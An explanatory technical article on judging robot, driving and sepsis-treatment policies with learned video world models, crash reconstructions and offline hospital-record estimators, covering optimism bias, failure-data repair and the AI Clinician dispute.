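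The team then used an image editor to change the opening scene and a second version of Veo to fill in the other camera views. They added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For comparison, they rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the model correctly predicted that a new object would reduce performance the most and the toys the least. Across these changes, the MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation 0.86. The videos also showed why the policy failed. In one, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a more familiar banana.

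For the safety test, a language model helped select scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request. It kept only scenes where the danger depended on both the image and the request. After the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated gripper touched a person's hand. After "close the laptop", the robot shut the lid on a pair of scissors. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved the same way.

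This shows that a video model can reveal a real danger before anyone gets hurt, but the study does not report how many dangers the model missed. Suppose a policy behaves dangerously in ten of 100 scenes and the simulator shows the danger in four of them. Testers who rebuild only those four scenes will confirm every prediction but learn nothing about the other six. To estimate the miss rate, they would also have to rebuild a sample of scenes in which the simulated robot behaved safely.

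Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge that contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate. In one video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. They also say that simulating a minute or more consistently is an unsolved problem. Both limits matter for safety, because injuries and breakages often depend on contact, and some dangers take longer than eight seconds to develop.

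### Success where the real action fails

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether video models show failure when a robot's actions should fail. It takes a successful sequence of actions, keeps the opening image the same, and introduces one of six faults: a weak grip, an early release, a slip while carrying, unsteady contact, a tilted wrist or an overshoot on approach. The paper defines optimism bias as the share of failing actions for which the model still shows success, and failure preservation as 1 minus that share.

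The evaluation covered 12 model configurations. Some took motor commands as input, and others took a description of the action in words. The table lists scores for six of the 12.

| Model | Tasks completed under normal commands | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, smaller version | 14% | 48.7% |
| The same after training on one robot's data | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, larger version | 18% | 12.8% |
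| The same after training on one robot's data | 92% | 12.8% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100% | 35.9% |
| Wan 2.1 | 58% | 87.2% |

The extra training made the smaller DreamDojo model much better at showing normal tasks but much worse at showing failures. Kling, a larger model, showed success for every normal task, but also for almost two thirds of the faulty actions.

These figures are somewhat uncertain. Automated judges scored the videos and agreed with human annotators a little over 85% of the time. Yang and colleagues also assumed that the faulty actions would fail, without executing them to check. A later study executed similar faults at a range of strengths in simulation, and 1,196 of the 1,680 altered sequences still succeeded. If some of MiraBench's faults are also harmless, the benchmark counts correct predictions of success as bias.

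### Why training data favour success

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and researchers often filter out the failures. If 990 of 1,000 recorded grasps succeed, a model that ignores the gripper and always shows the object rising will be right 99% of the time, even though it hasn't learned what happens when the grip is too weak.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove a simple version of this point. Suppose the data contain only one action, π(x), for each situation x. For any predictor f(x,a) that takes the action into account, define another that ignores it:

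h(x) = f(x, π(x))

The two predictors give the same answer on every training record, so the data can't show which one is right about other actions. A trained model may still learn something about those actions from related situations, but fitting the records doesn't require it to. The support problem therefore remains even in a model trained on millions of videos.

### Repairing a model with failures

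The obvious remedy is to add failures to the training data. In a method they call CureWM, Xu and colleagues alter successful demonstrations at a chosen moment, leave the earlier actions unchanged, and run the altered sequences in a simulator or on a robot. They then train the existing model further on both the failures and the sequences that still succeeded.

The main test used LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks on which the model predicts a value for success. After further training on the official data alone, the model rated 79.6% of 484 real failures as likely successes. With CureWM, this fell to 30.2%, although the average over four separately trained models was 37.9%. The chance that a successful sequence received a higher value than a failed one rose from 49.5%, no better than a coin toss, to 74.3%. However, the share of successful sequences rated as failures also rose, from 31.0%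 to 38.0%.

The team tested predictions for a real robot arm that moved cups by measuring whether the predicted image was closer to the recorded success or the recorded failure. Predictions for failing actions were closer to the success in 27 of 30 cases after training on successes alone, and in 10 of 30 with CureWM. Human raters who did not know which model had made each video judged 8 of the 15 failing actions in the first half of this test to be successes before the repair training, and none afterwards.

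The type of failure used in training affected how far apart the model valued successful and failing actions. In a matched comparison, Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 failures from fresh policy runs and another on 140 altered demonstrations. The average gap in value was 0.014 with the fresh failures and 0.124 with the altered demonstrations. One likely reason is that an altered demonstration shows two actions with different results from the same starting point. The fresh failures also differed in type and timing, which may have contributed to the result.

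A model can eliminate optimism bias by predicting that every action will fail, but it would then have no practical use. On LIBERO-10, another set of tasks, the repaired model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99.4% of successes as failures. The repair also transferred poorly from cups to cubes. The method requires someone to carry out the failing actions, as with the deliberate violations used to train Recovery RL's critic.

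*DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) avoids this requirement. It changes the end point of a recorded movement, has the model generate a video of the outcome, and scores the video with a second model trained on human annotations of visible defects. A video in which a cup rises after the gripper misses it is clearly wrong, even if nobody has filmed that movement. Reinforcement learning then makes the first model less likely to generate such videos. On 160 altered movements, human annotators found defects in how the robot and objects interacted in 6.3% of videos, down from 48.1%.

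In a separate test with four policies and three simulated tasks, the average error in predicted success rates was 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for a baseline. The test used 240 action sequences across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. Each rate was therefore based on about ten sequences, so one wrong outcome could change it by about ten points. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar method that also rewards videos for following the commanded motion.

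Li and colleagues admit that their judge may reward physics that looks plausible but is wrong. It can predict that an unsupported cup will fall, but it may not be able to predict whether a loosely held cup will slip. If both outcomes look natural, only a real trial or a reliable physical calculation can determine which would happen.

### A correct ranking with the wrong boundary

A model can show too many successes for failing actions and still rank policies correctly. Let t be the share of real successes that it shows as successes, and b the share of real failures that it shows as successes. If these shares are the same for every policy, a policy with real success rate R has the predicted rate

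predicted rate = tR + b(1 − R).

With t = 75% and b = 50%, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time has a predicted success rate of 70%, and one that succeeds 40% of the time has a predicted rate of 60%. The ranking is correct, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to 10 because the stronger policy is underestimated by 10 points and the weaker one is overestimated by 20. A policy that always fails would have a predicted rate of 50%. So predicted success rates that are too low overall, as in the Veo study, don't show that a model rarely mistakes failures for successes.

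The ranking stays correct as long as t is greater than b. If the rates on LIBERO-Goal applied to whole policies, the model without CureWM would have t = 69% and b = 80%, so it would tend to rank the policies in the wrong order. With CureWM, it would have t = 62% and b = 30%. Xu and colleagues did not test policy ranking.

The same shrinkage affects the boundary between conditions in which a policy works and those in which it fails. With t = 75% and b = 50%, a real drop in success rate from 100% to 0% appears as a drop from 75% to 50%. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined this boundary using 60 pairs of conditions in a conventional simulator. The conditions in each pair differed only by a small change in an object's position, angle or size, but that change shifted a policy's success rate by at least 30 percentage points. The study then ran the same policies inside seven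 world models, which understated the shift in 95.2% of the 420 comparisons.

In one pair, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two of the world models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement. Shrinkage alone can't produce a predicted improvement, so the share of failures that look like successes must also depend on the angle. A tester who relied on any of the seven models would have approved the policy for an angle at which it never succeeded.

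The models were also often wrong about how policies fail. Zhang and colleagues divided 20 tasks into stages and recorded where each of five policies failed, with 50 runs per policy and task. The model that best tracked overall success had a correlation of 0.597 with the simulator on success rates but only 0.052 on the stage of failure. Repeated runs of the simulator gave 0.942 and 0.903, so chance does not explain the difference. In one task, 66% of the simulator's runs failed while the robot was grasping a small block, but one world model put most of the failures at the placing stage, which might lead an engineer to work on placing instead of grasping.

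The boundary test treats a conventional simulator as the truth, so it does not show how well the predicted boundaries match those of a real robot. It also selects sharp changes, which are the hardest for a model that smooths its predictions but are also the ones that matter for safety. The drop in the bottle example averages five percentage points per degree, far steeper than most people would assume when setting a smoothness limit.

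### Training a policy inside the model that judges it

Wang and colleagues warn that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising them, because a learner that searches for high scores can find and exploit the simulator's errors. Those errors have fewer chances to affect the result when the simulator only ranks a few finished policies.

Suppose a planner considers 1,000 action sequences, of which 100 would really succeed. At the repaired LIBERO-Goal rates, 62% of the good sequences (62) and 30% of the bad ones (270) would look successful. A sequence chosen at random from these 332 would fail 81% of the time. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times and rewards false successes as much as real ones. For example, if an object tends to snap into the gripper before contact, the policy may learn to close the gripper too early, which would raise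 its simulated score while making its real performance worse.

Even so, training inside a learned model can work. In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a critic to distinguish the model's videos from recordings of the same actions, using features that reflect how a scene changes more than how it looks. They then train the world model to make its videos harder to distinguish from the recordings. The critic compares several consecutive stretches of video at once, because a failed grasp may become visible only when the arm lifts. In simulation, the chance that a failed sequence outranked a successful one fell from 28.8% to 15.1%. Before this training, the model overrated weak policies the most. The formula above predicts this when b is high, because a weak policy has more failures that can look like successes.

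Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to improve policies inside the model and tested the results on a real two-armed robot. The four tasks were righting a bottle, grasping a pen, stacking cups and inserting a test tube, with 50 trials of each. Training in the model raised average success by 20 percentage points over the starting policy, compared with 8 points for training in the uncorrected model.

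The world model stayed fixed while the policy changed, and Liu and colleagues note that an improving policy may reach states outside the model's training data. The model's predictions could then get worse just as the policy comes to depend on them. The trials also measured task success, which is a poor guide to the risk of rare damage. A high score in the learned model used for training is weak evidence of how a policy will behave elsewhere, so the policy also needs testing in a different simulator or in real trials where failure does no harm.

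### Replaying fatal crashes

Fatal crashes are so rare that measuring a vehicle's effect on them through road testing alone could take more than ten billion miles of driving. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) instead replayed crashes that had already happened. All of them worked at Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service. They reconstructed fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of the service's operating area, using police reports to work out how the vehicles had moved before impact.

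The simulation replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's driving system. Like a counterfactual in a structural causal model, it changed one part of the event and was meant to keep the rest the same. The final set had 72 crashes and 91 replaced drivers. Of those drivers, 52 had initiated the crash with an unexpected manoeuvre and 39 had been responding to someone else's.

| Driver replaced | Cases | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Little or no change |
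|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Responder | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

In all the unchanged cases, another vehicle had hit the car from behind. The perfect result for initiators was partly to be expected, since a system that obeys speed limits and traffic lights will not start a crash by speeding or running a red light. Fifty-two successes in 52 cases are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.6% by the formula for harmless tries, even if these crashes are a random sample of future ones and every simulated outcome is correct.

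The second condition is strong. Scanlon and colleagues produced a single outcome for each case and did not model uncertainty in the reconstructions or in the system's performance. If a police report puts a car two metres from its true position, a simulated near miss could have been a collision in reality. The study also covers only crashes that human drivers had. An automated system might cause other kinds, for instance by braking for an object that is not there, and their frequency cannot be estimated from records of human crashes.

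Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) presented the results to the public as encouraging, but they should not be treated as a comprehensive estimate of safety, according to the paper itself. It compares Waymo's system with the people in the original crashes, who may have been drunk or distracted. Waymo's follow-up, *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, uses a tougher comparison, a reference model of a human driver in the responder's role. It leaves out the cases in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, so it does not test the situations in which Waymo's system had failed to help.

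### Waymo's world model

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a learned simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. The simulator produces camera images and lidar data, which are distances measured with laser light. Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout, other road users or the weather. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

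Waymo says the model can simulate events that its cars have never recorded, such as meeting a tornado or an elephant, because Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos. It also says the simulation stays realistic when the car takes a very different route from the recorded one, whereas methods that only reconstruct the original scene break down. Waymo's announcement supports these claims with example videos but gives no figures on how often simulated outcomes match real ones. MiraBench is an independent test of robot models, and its error rates may not apply to Waymo's simulator.

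One proposed use is to test whether a car that yielded could safely have continued. The answer depends on what the other driver would have done, which the recording doesn't show. If the training videos mostly show drivers who brake in time, the simulator may make the other car brake too, just as robot models make a failed grasp succeed. Testers could check part of this by giving the simulator the first seconds of recorded near misses and crashes, along with the actions the car took, and comparing the predicted endings with the real ones. They couldn't do this for a scene generated entirely from a written prompt, because it has no real ending.

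## Evaluating treatment policies from hospital records

Researchers who learn treatment policies from hospital records have studied sepsis more than any other condition. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about how much fluid to give and when to start vasopressors. The records therefore contain different choices for similar patients, and researchers hoped a program could learn which choices were best.

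### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, introduced a program that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. They built it from 17,083 admissions to intensive care at one Boston hospital, as follows:

1. Cut up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, and describe each step with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
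2. Group similar steps into 750 clusters. Each cluster is a state.
3. Sort the doses of each treatment into five levels, including none. This gives 25 possible actions.
4. Give a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death, with γ = 0.99.
5. Count how often each action led from one state to another, leave out transitions with fewer than five records, and compute the best policy in the resulting dynamics model.

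The team repeated this 500 times with different patients and clusters, and scored each policy on held-out patients with weighted importance sampling. They kept the policy with the highest 95% lower bound and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. The doctors' policy had a median value of 56.9 there, and the AI Clinician's had 84.5. The AI Clinician would have given vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%, and less fluid on average. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

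These values are easier to judge as mortality rates. The Boston episodes lasted about 14 steps on average, and survival in an episode of that length has a discounted value of 100 × 0.99¹³, or about 88. On that basis, 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 18%, close to the 16.4% recorded in the second set of hospitals, and the AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to about 2%. Even without discounting, the two values would imply mortality of 22% and 8%. The same paper notes that attempts to develop new treatments for sepsis had failed to reduce mortality for 10 to 15 years, so it would be remarkable if changing the doses of two existing treatments could prevent most of the deaths.

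The estimate also effectively depends on fewer patients than the database contains. The learned policy picks one action in each state, so a patient's weight would fall to zero if the doctor chose differently even once. To prevent this, the team assumed that the policy takes its preferred action 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. Other things being equal, one disagreement still divides a patient's weight by about 2,400. When the team kept the learned policy fixed and estimated the doctors' policy from 500 different clusterings, the lower bound on the learned policy's value was above the upper bound on the doctors' in only 66.4% of cases.

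### The dispute

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) found that a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors also scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They wrote that this "does not pass the smell test".

Jeter and colleagues then built their own version from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, using one-hour steps. Their learned policy had a value of 40, compared with 15 to 20 for the doctors, but for one patient it recommended no treatment for much of a 15-hour period in which blood pressure was below the usual target. They attributed the policy's high value to the evaluation method. Some patients die despite good care, and their deaths lower the doctors' score. Those deaths barely affect the learned policy's score if it would have treated the patients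 differently, so a policy can score higher by recommending different treatment from the doctors' in the hardest cases.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the no-drug estimate counts only patients who received no drugs, and that these were the healthiest patients. They argued that this bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because a policy that benefited from it would mostly recommend no treatment, and theirs recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. They also simulated 2.5 million patients in their model, which predicted 22.47% mortality; the true figure was 22.5%.

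The reply is right that the critics used different patients and a different model, and that one patient's chart proves little. But the simulation followed the doctors' policy, so its accuracy is not evidence about the AI Clinician's policy. A frequency of 5% may be enough to evaluate one decision, but very few patients would match the policy at all 14 or so decisions in an episode. Selection can also make a policy that recommends drugs look better than it is, because patients whose doctors could keep them on a low, steady dose were probably healthier than those who needed more.

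Both sides agreed that the system was not ready for use on patients. Komorowski and colleagues described it as a proof of concept tested only on past records. They called for prospective trials, in which researchers plan the comparison before following new patients.

### Why withholding treatment scores well

Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have mild sepsis, receive no drugs, and survive 95% of the time. The other 700 have severe sepsis, always receive drugs, and survive 70% of the time. Overall survival is 77.5%. For a policy that treats nobody, every mild patient has an importance weight of 1 and every severe patient has a weight of 0. The self-normalised estimate is therefore 95%, which would be right only if severe patients did as well without drugs as mild ones. The error comes from missing support, as with the high dose, and not from confounding, since the records describe severity perfectly.

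Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern in records of 19,275 sepsis patients. Under a weighted per-decision estimator, never treating anyone appeared to beat every other policy, including the doctors' and a learned one. Only about 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received the learned policy's action at every step. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients, so the learned policy's estimate came mostly from short, unusual stays. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients' treatment at every step.

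Adding a fitted model narrowed the spread of the estimates and made the learned policy look best. But the model estimated that policy's value at about 70, while saving every patient would be worth only about 50 for stays of average length. Some of this overestimate carried over into the doubly robust estimate.

Newer policies have the same problem. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.9 out of 500 patients for its main policy, with one patient carrying two thirds of the total weight. For a conventional learned policy in the same test, one patient carried nearly all of it. The paper also cites an earlier sepsis study with an effective sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531. Fitted Q evaluation uses more of the records than these figures suggest, as the paper points out, but it has to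 extrapolate wherever the policy departs from what the doctors did.

### Reward, time step and state

Choices that researchers make before any learning starts can change which policy looks best. In 2024, Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on public sepsis records. The ranking of learning algorithms changed considerably with the reward, the definition of the problem and the evaluation measure. In some settings, random policies beat the learned ones.

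Researchers disagree on medical grounds about what to reward. Jeter and colleagues objected that a learner rewarded only for survival doesn't learn that vasopressors treat low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that treatments can improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels and still make long-term survival worse. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) defines seven rewards for the same records, based on different combinations of organ-failure scores, blood pressure, lactate, oxygen and clotting time. Each reasonably summarizes recovery, but a policy that scores well on one won't necessarily score well on another.

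The time step matters because a vasopressor acts almost at once. Within a four-hour step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give the drug, and the pressure can recover. The average for that step may then be normal, and the learner may estimate that vasopressors benefit patients with normal blood pressure. Shorter steps avoid this but make evaluation harder because they increase the number of decisions, from 20 to 80 over 80 hours of records if the step is cut from four hours to one.

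Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients. To make the comparison fair, they converted each policy's actions to test it on records with other step lengths. One-hour and two-hour policies did best overall when the learner used a fixed estimate of the doctors' policy, but the pattern changed with a different learning setup. They also capped each patient's weight at 1.438 to the power of the number of steps. This cap is about 1,400 for 20 steps and four trillion for 80, so for hourly decisions it does little to prevent a single patient from dominating the estimate.

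Small changes to how the states are defined can matter as much. Gottesman and colleagues had already found that new random clusterings changed most treatment recommendations. When they increased the number of clusters from 100 to 200, agreement with the original recommendations fell to 14%. The available actions also affected the recommendations. A learner that could only decide when to put patients on a ventilator did so far more often than doctors, apparently because it identified patients who needed help and had no other treatment to choose. The excess disappeared when the learner could also give fluids and vasopressors.

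### When matching the policy looks beneficial

The second piece of evidence for the AI Clinician was that patients did best when their doses matched its recommendations. Mortality plotted against the difference between actual and recommended dose forms a U shape, with the lowest mortality near zero. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same chart for a random policy and for one that never treats, and got similar U shapes. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises as doses get further from almost any low recommendation.

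Averaging can also hide large disagreements. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little appears in their chart as a perfect match.

Adjusting for severity doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), mortality rose with distance from each of four learned policies after adjustment for age, organ failure, ventilation and other signs of illness. But it also rose with distance from a random policy (coefficient 0.24, compared with 0.31 to 0.60 for the learned policies). Days free of organ support were a better test, because they fell with distance from all the learned policies but not from the random one. A study that presents agreement with a policy as evidence for that policy should at least report the same analysis for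 a random one.

### Advice only where doctors differ

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, ask readers of studies that evaluate treatment policies from hospital records to check whether the program had all the information that influenced the doctors, how many patients the estimate really uses, and whether the policy will behave as intended in practice. They conclude that records are more reliable for refining existing care than for discovering new treatments.

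Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, apply this idea to dangerously low blood pressure. They searched the records of 15,653 intensive-care stays for groups of similar patients whom doctors had often treated differently, giving no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both. They found 19 such groups among 102,844 time points. Their policy makes recommendations only for these groups and otherwise follows usual practice.

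| Policy | Patients | Patients effectively used |
|---|---|---|
| Learned sepsis policy, Gottesman and colleagues | 3,855 | 25 |
| Doctors' most common action, same study | 3,855 | 167 |
| Language-model sepsis policy | 500 | 1.9 |
| Low blood pressure policies, Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 | 705 to 785 |

The first two rows count patients who matched the policy at every step, and the others use the effective sample size formula. The difference is still large. The three policies in the last row, each learned with a different reward, also scored better than current practice, at −0.30 to −0.48 compared with −0.67.

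A policy with only 19 groups is small enough for doctors to read in full, and this exposed a problem that the statistics had not shown. For the two groups with the lowest blood pressure, policies trained on two of the three rewards recommended no treatment. Many of these patients died whatever their doctors did, so the learning algorithm estimated little benefit from treating them. The recommendations for other groups were more plausible. For patients with borderline blood pressure and otherwise normal results, two policies recommended waiting where doctors tended to give vasopressors. Zhang and colleagues present such disagreements as questions for further study and don't claim that the policies are right.

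### Finding treatments to avoid

Hospital records may be better for identifying dangerous treatments than for finding the best one. In 2021, Fatemi and colleagues used these records to search for medical dead-ends, which are states from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows. A safe policy should avoid treatments that lead to these states.

Their method gives a reward of −1 for death and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The best possible action value, Q_D(s,a), is then minus the probability of death after treatment a, assuming the best available care from then on. The policy must satisfy

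π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s,a).

Suppose a drug leads to a dead-end 30% of the time, and 10% of the remaining patients die even with the best care. The total risk of death is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37, so Q_D is −0.37 and the policy may choose the drug at most 63% of the time. The limit would be 70% if Q_D counted only the risk of a dead-end, but it also includes other deaths. A second network estimates the probability of recovery, and a treatment is more suspect when both networks predict a poor outcome.

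The team found apparent dead-ends in the records of sepsis patients, as well as treatments that the method would have advised against. The method's task is easier than finding the best treatment, because it only has to recognise choices that repeatedly ended badly. But a dead-end is defined by what happens under whatever treatment follows, including treatments that nobody tried. The networks can miss a real dead-end if they overrate an untried rescue treatment, and can report a false one if an effective rescue exists but doctors never used it. They also can't warn about the high dose in the dose example, because nobody has died from it yet.

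Unrecorded decisions to stop treatment can create false dead-ends. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) trained a policy that recommended vasopressors for nearly all patients close to death. Doctors gave these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. The researchers explain that families, after talking to doctors, often decide to end intensive treatment, and that the training data did not include these decisions. A learner could wrongly attribute the deaths that follow to a hopeless state or to the last treatment given.

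Komorowski and colleagues tried to remove such cases by excluding patients who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of the recorded period and died within 24 hours. But because this rule depends on the outcome, it removes patients who died soon after the drug was stopped and keeps those who survived, which could make stopping look safer than it is.

### Asking clinicians about treatments not given

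Clinicians can often judge what another treatment would have done, and an evaluator can use these judgements as extra data. Tang and Wiens proposed such a method in 2023. For each logged patient, an expert may provide an annotation g, the expected result of an action that the patient did not receive. The estimator gives each patient a total share of 1 and divides it between the real outcome and the annotations:

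V̂ = average over patients of [ c₀w₀r + Σ cₐwₐgₐ ], with c₀ + Σ cₐ = 1.

Here r is the real outcome, and each c is the share given to one outcome or annotation. Each w is the target policy's probability for that action divided by the action's frequency in the enlarged data, weighted by the shares. Adding the annotations as new patients would be wrong in general. For example, if experts annotated only severe cases, the enlarged log would contain too many severe patients.

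In the dose example, suppose experts judge what the high dose would have done for each of the 400 low-dose patients, and each of these patients' shares is split equally. The low and high doses then each make up 20% of the enlarged data, so both weights are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimate is

V̂ = 0.4 × (0.5 × 2.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 2.5 × g) = 0.40 + 0.5g.

If the experts expect 90% survival on the high dose, the estimate is 85%. If the true survival rate is 20%, the correct value is 50%, so the estimate is 35 percentage points too high. More experts would help only if their errors were independent. In longer episodes, each expert also has to predict the final result under the new policy, which is much harder than predicting the next blood pressure reading.

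CANDOR, which Mandyam and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces the damage that biased annotations can do. It is a doubly robust estimator that can use annotations in the fitted model, in the importance weights or in both. The team proved that imperfect annotations are most useful in the model alone:

V̂ = average over patients of [ Σ π(a|s) Q̂⁺(s,a) + w(r − Q̂⁺(s,a)) ].

CANDOR fits the model Q̂⁺ to both real outcomes and annotations, but calculates the correction from real outcomes only. Suppose experts also judge the low dose for the 600 patients who got no drug, and expect 90% survival instead of the true 80%. Pooling these judgements with the 400 real outcomes gives a model prediction of 86%. If the annotations counted as outcomes, the low-dose half of the proposed policy would contribute 0.5 × 86 = 43 points. CANDOR's correction of 0.5 × (80 − 86) = −3 points brings the contribution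 back to the correct 40.

As with any doubly robust estimate, the unsupported high-dose half gets no correction, so the experts' error there remains in full. Comparing their judgements with known low-dose outcomes would still show whether they tend to be optimistic, but they might be wrong about the high dose in a different way.

### Letting physiology take over

A model of the body can supply information that neither records nor opinions contain. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (Cao, 2026) does this with a digital twin, a simulation fitted to individual patients that combines known physiology with a learned correction. The example is predicting what would happen to the weight of people taking a drug such as semaglutide for weight loss if they stopped after six months. Some patients who lose a lot of weight without side effects essentially never stop, so records contain no outcomes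 for similar patients who did.

Like the ranges for unsupported actions, the method splits the value into a supported and an unsupported part, but it sorts patients instead of actions. For the supported patients, the twin serves as the model in a doubly robust estimator. For the unsupported patients, the answer depends on an equation for the change in weight x since treatment began:

dx/dt = −[Pu + (β + k)x]/ρ + r

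The drug level u runs from 0 to 1, and P is how much the drug reduces daily food intake at full strength. As people lose weight, they use less energy (β) and their appetite grows (k, which the drug weakens). The constant ρ converts energy into body weight, and r stands for anything the physiology leaves out. Without the drug and with r = 0, the equation predicts that people eventually regain all the weight. Trials suggest they regain about three quarters, so r can't be zero.

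Cao therefore limits the size of r to ε and finds every result for the unsupported patients that fits both the records and this limit. A small ε relies heavily on the physiology and gives a narrow range, while a very large ε gives the same bounds as using no physiology. The limit ε is similar to the smoothness limit L, but doctors can relate ε to a specific mechanism.

The test used simulated patients. Four twins fitted to the same data had errors between 0.06 and 1.37 percentage points of weight loss on supported patients, and correction with real outcomes reduced every error to 0.04 points or less. The unsupported group made up 10.6% of patients and had a true average loss of 5.67%. An ordinary regression was wrong by 0.49 points for this group, with no indication of the error. The data ruled out r = 0 in every run. For each tested ε that the data did not rule out, the range covered the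 true value at least 99.5% of the time. The ranges were 1.7 to 3.0 points wide. At the correct ε, the range for the unsupported group was at most 2.8 points wide, which adds only about 0.3 points of uncertainty to the average for all patients.

As with L, real data can show that ε is too small but not that it is large enough. The simulation also favoured the method, because the twin could represent the form of the missing effect and because the effect occurred in supported patients too. Many of those patients had stopped the drug, which gave the twin examples of stopping. In the dose example, a twin would have no examples of the high dose, so any toxicity that appears only at that dose would have to come from the equations.

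### What happened when policies met patients

Most published results still come from records alone. In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used 26,700 stays from two databases to estimate that their policy would lower hospital mortality. In the larger database, two thirds of patients had missing values, and the team filled in a median of 87% of those patients' data by rule. In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimated that sepsis mortality would be 19.6% lower with their method than with the best competing one. Neither team used its policy to treat patients.

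In 2025, Kalimouttou and colleagues published a learned rule for when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in septic shock. The rule would have given it to 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. In records from other hospitals, after adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of death were 19% lower for patients whose treatment had been similar to what the rule recommended. This is stronger evidence than a result from a single hospital, but the study did not use the rule to treat anyone, and the comparison still depends on how closely past doctors' decisions matched the rule.

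The clearest prospective evidence is a 2023 trial in which Wang and colleagues tested a learned insulin policy on 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, which met the goal set before the trial. Insulin is a favourable case for learning from records because glucose responds within hours and doctors measure it several times a day. But the trial had no comparison group, and glucose often improves in hospital anyway, so the result doesn't show that the policy did better than doctors would have.

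| Policy | Used to treat patients in the study? | Was the offline estimate borne out? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician, 2018 | No | Not tested |
| Low blood pressure, 2022 | No | Not tested |
| Insulin, 2023 | Yes, 16 patients | Glucose improved, but without a comparison group |
| Ventilator settings, 2024 | No | Not tested |
| Vasopressin, 2025 | No | Consistent with other hospitals' records, but no trial |

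The AI Clinician's developers planned to test it in UK hospitals, according to *AI clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*. The system also became the basis for research on how doctors respond to AI treatment advice, including *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023). *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) continues this research.

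How doctors respond matters because a hospital that introduces such a system gets the policy's advice and the doctors' reactions together. For a single decision, if doctors accept the advice in state s with probability q(s), the average outcome changes by

E[ q(s) × (Q(s, advised action) − Q(s, doctor's action)) ].

The combination can do better than either the policy or the doctors alone if doctors reject the harmful advice and accept the rest, but it can do worse if they accept advice mainly when they are unsure and the policy is least reliable for those patients. Records from before the system existed contain no information about q(s).

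A small randomised trial could test the largest claims. If the AI Clinician really reduced mortality from 18% to 2%, a trial with about 50 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a more believable reduction, from 20% to 17%, with the same probability would take about 2,600 patients in each group.
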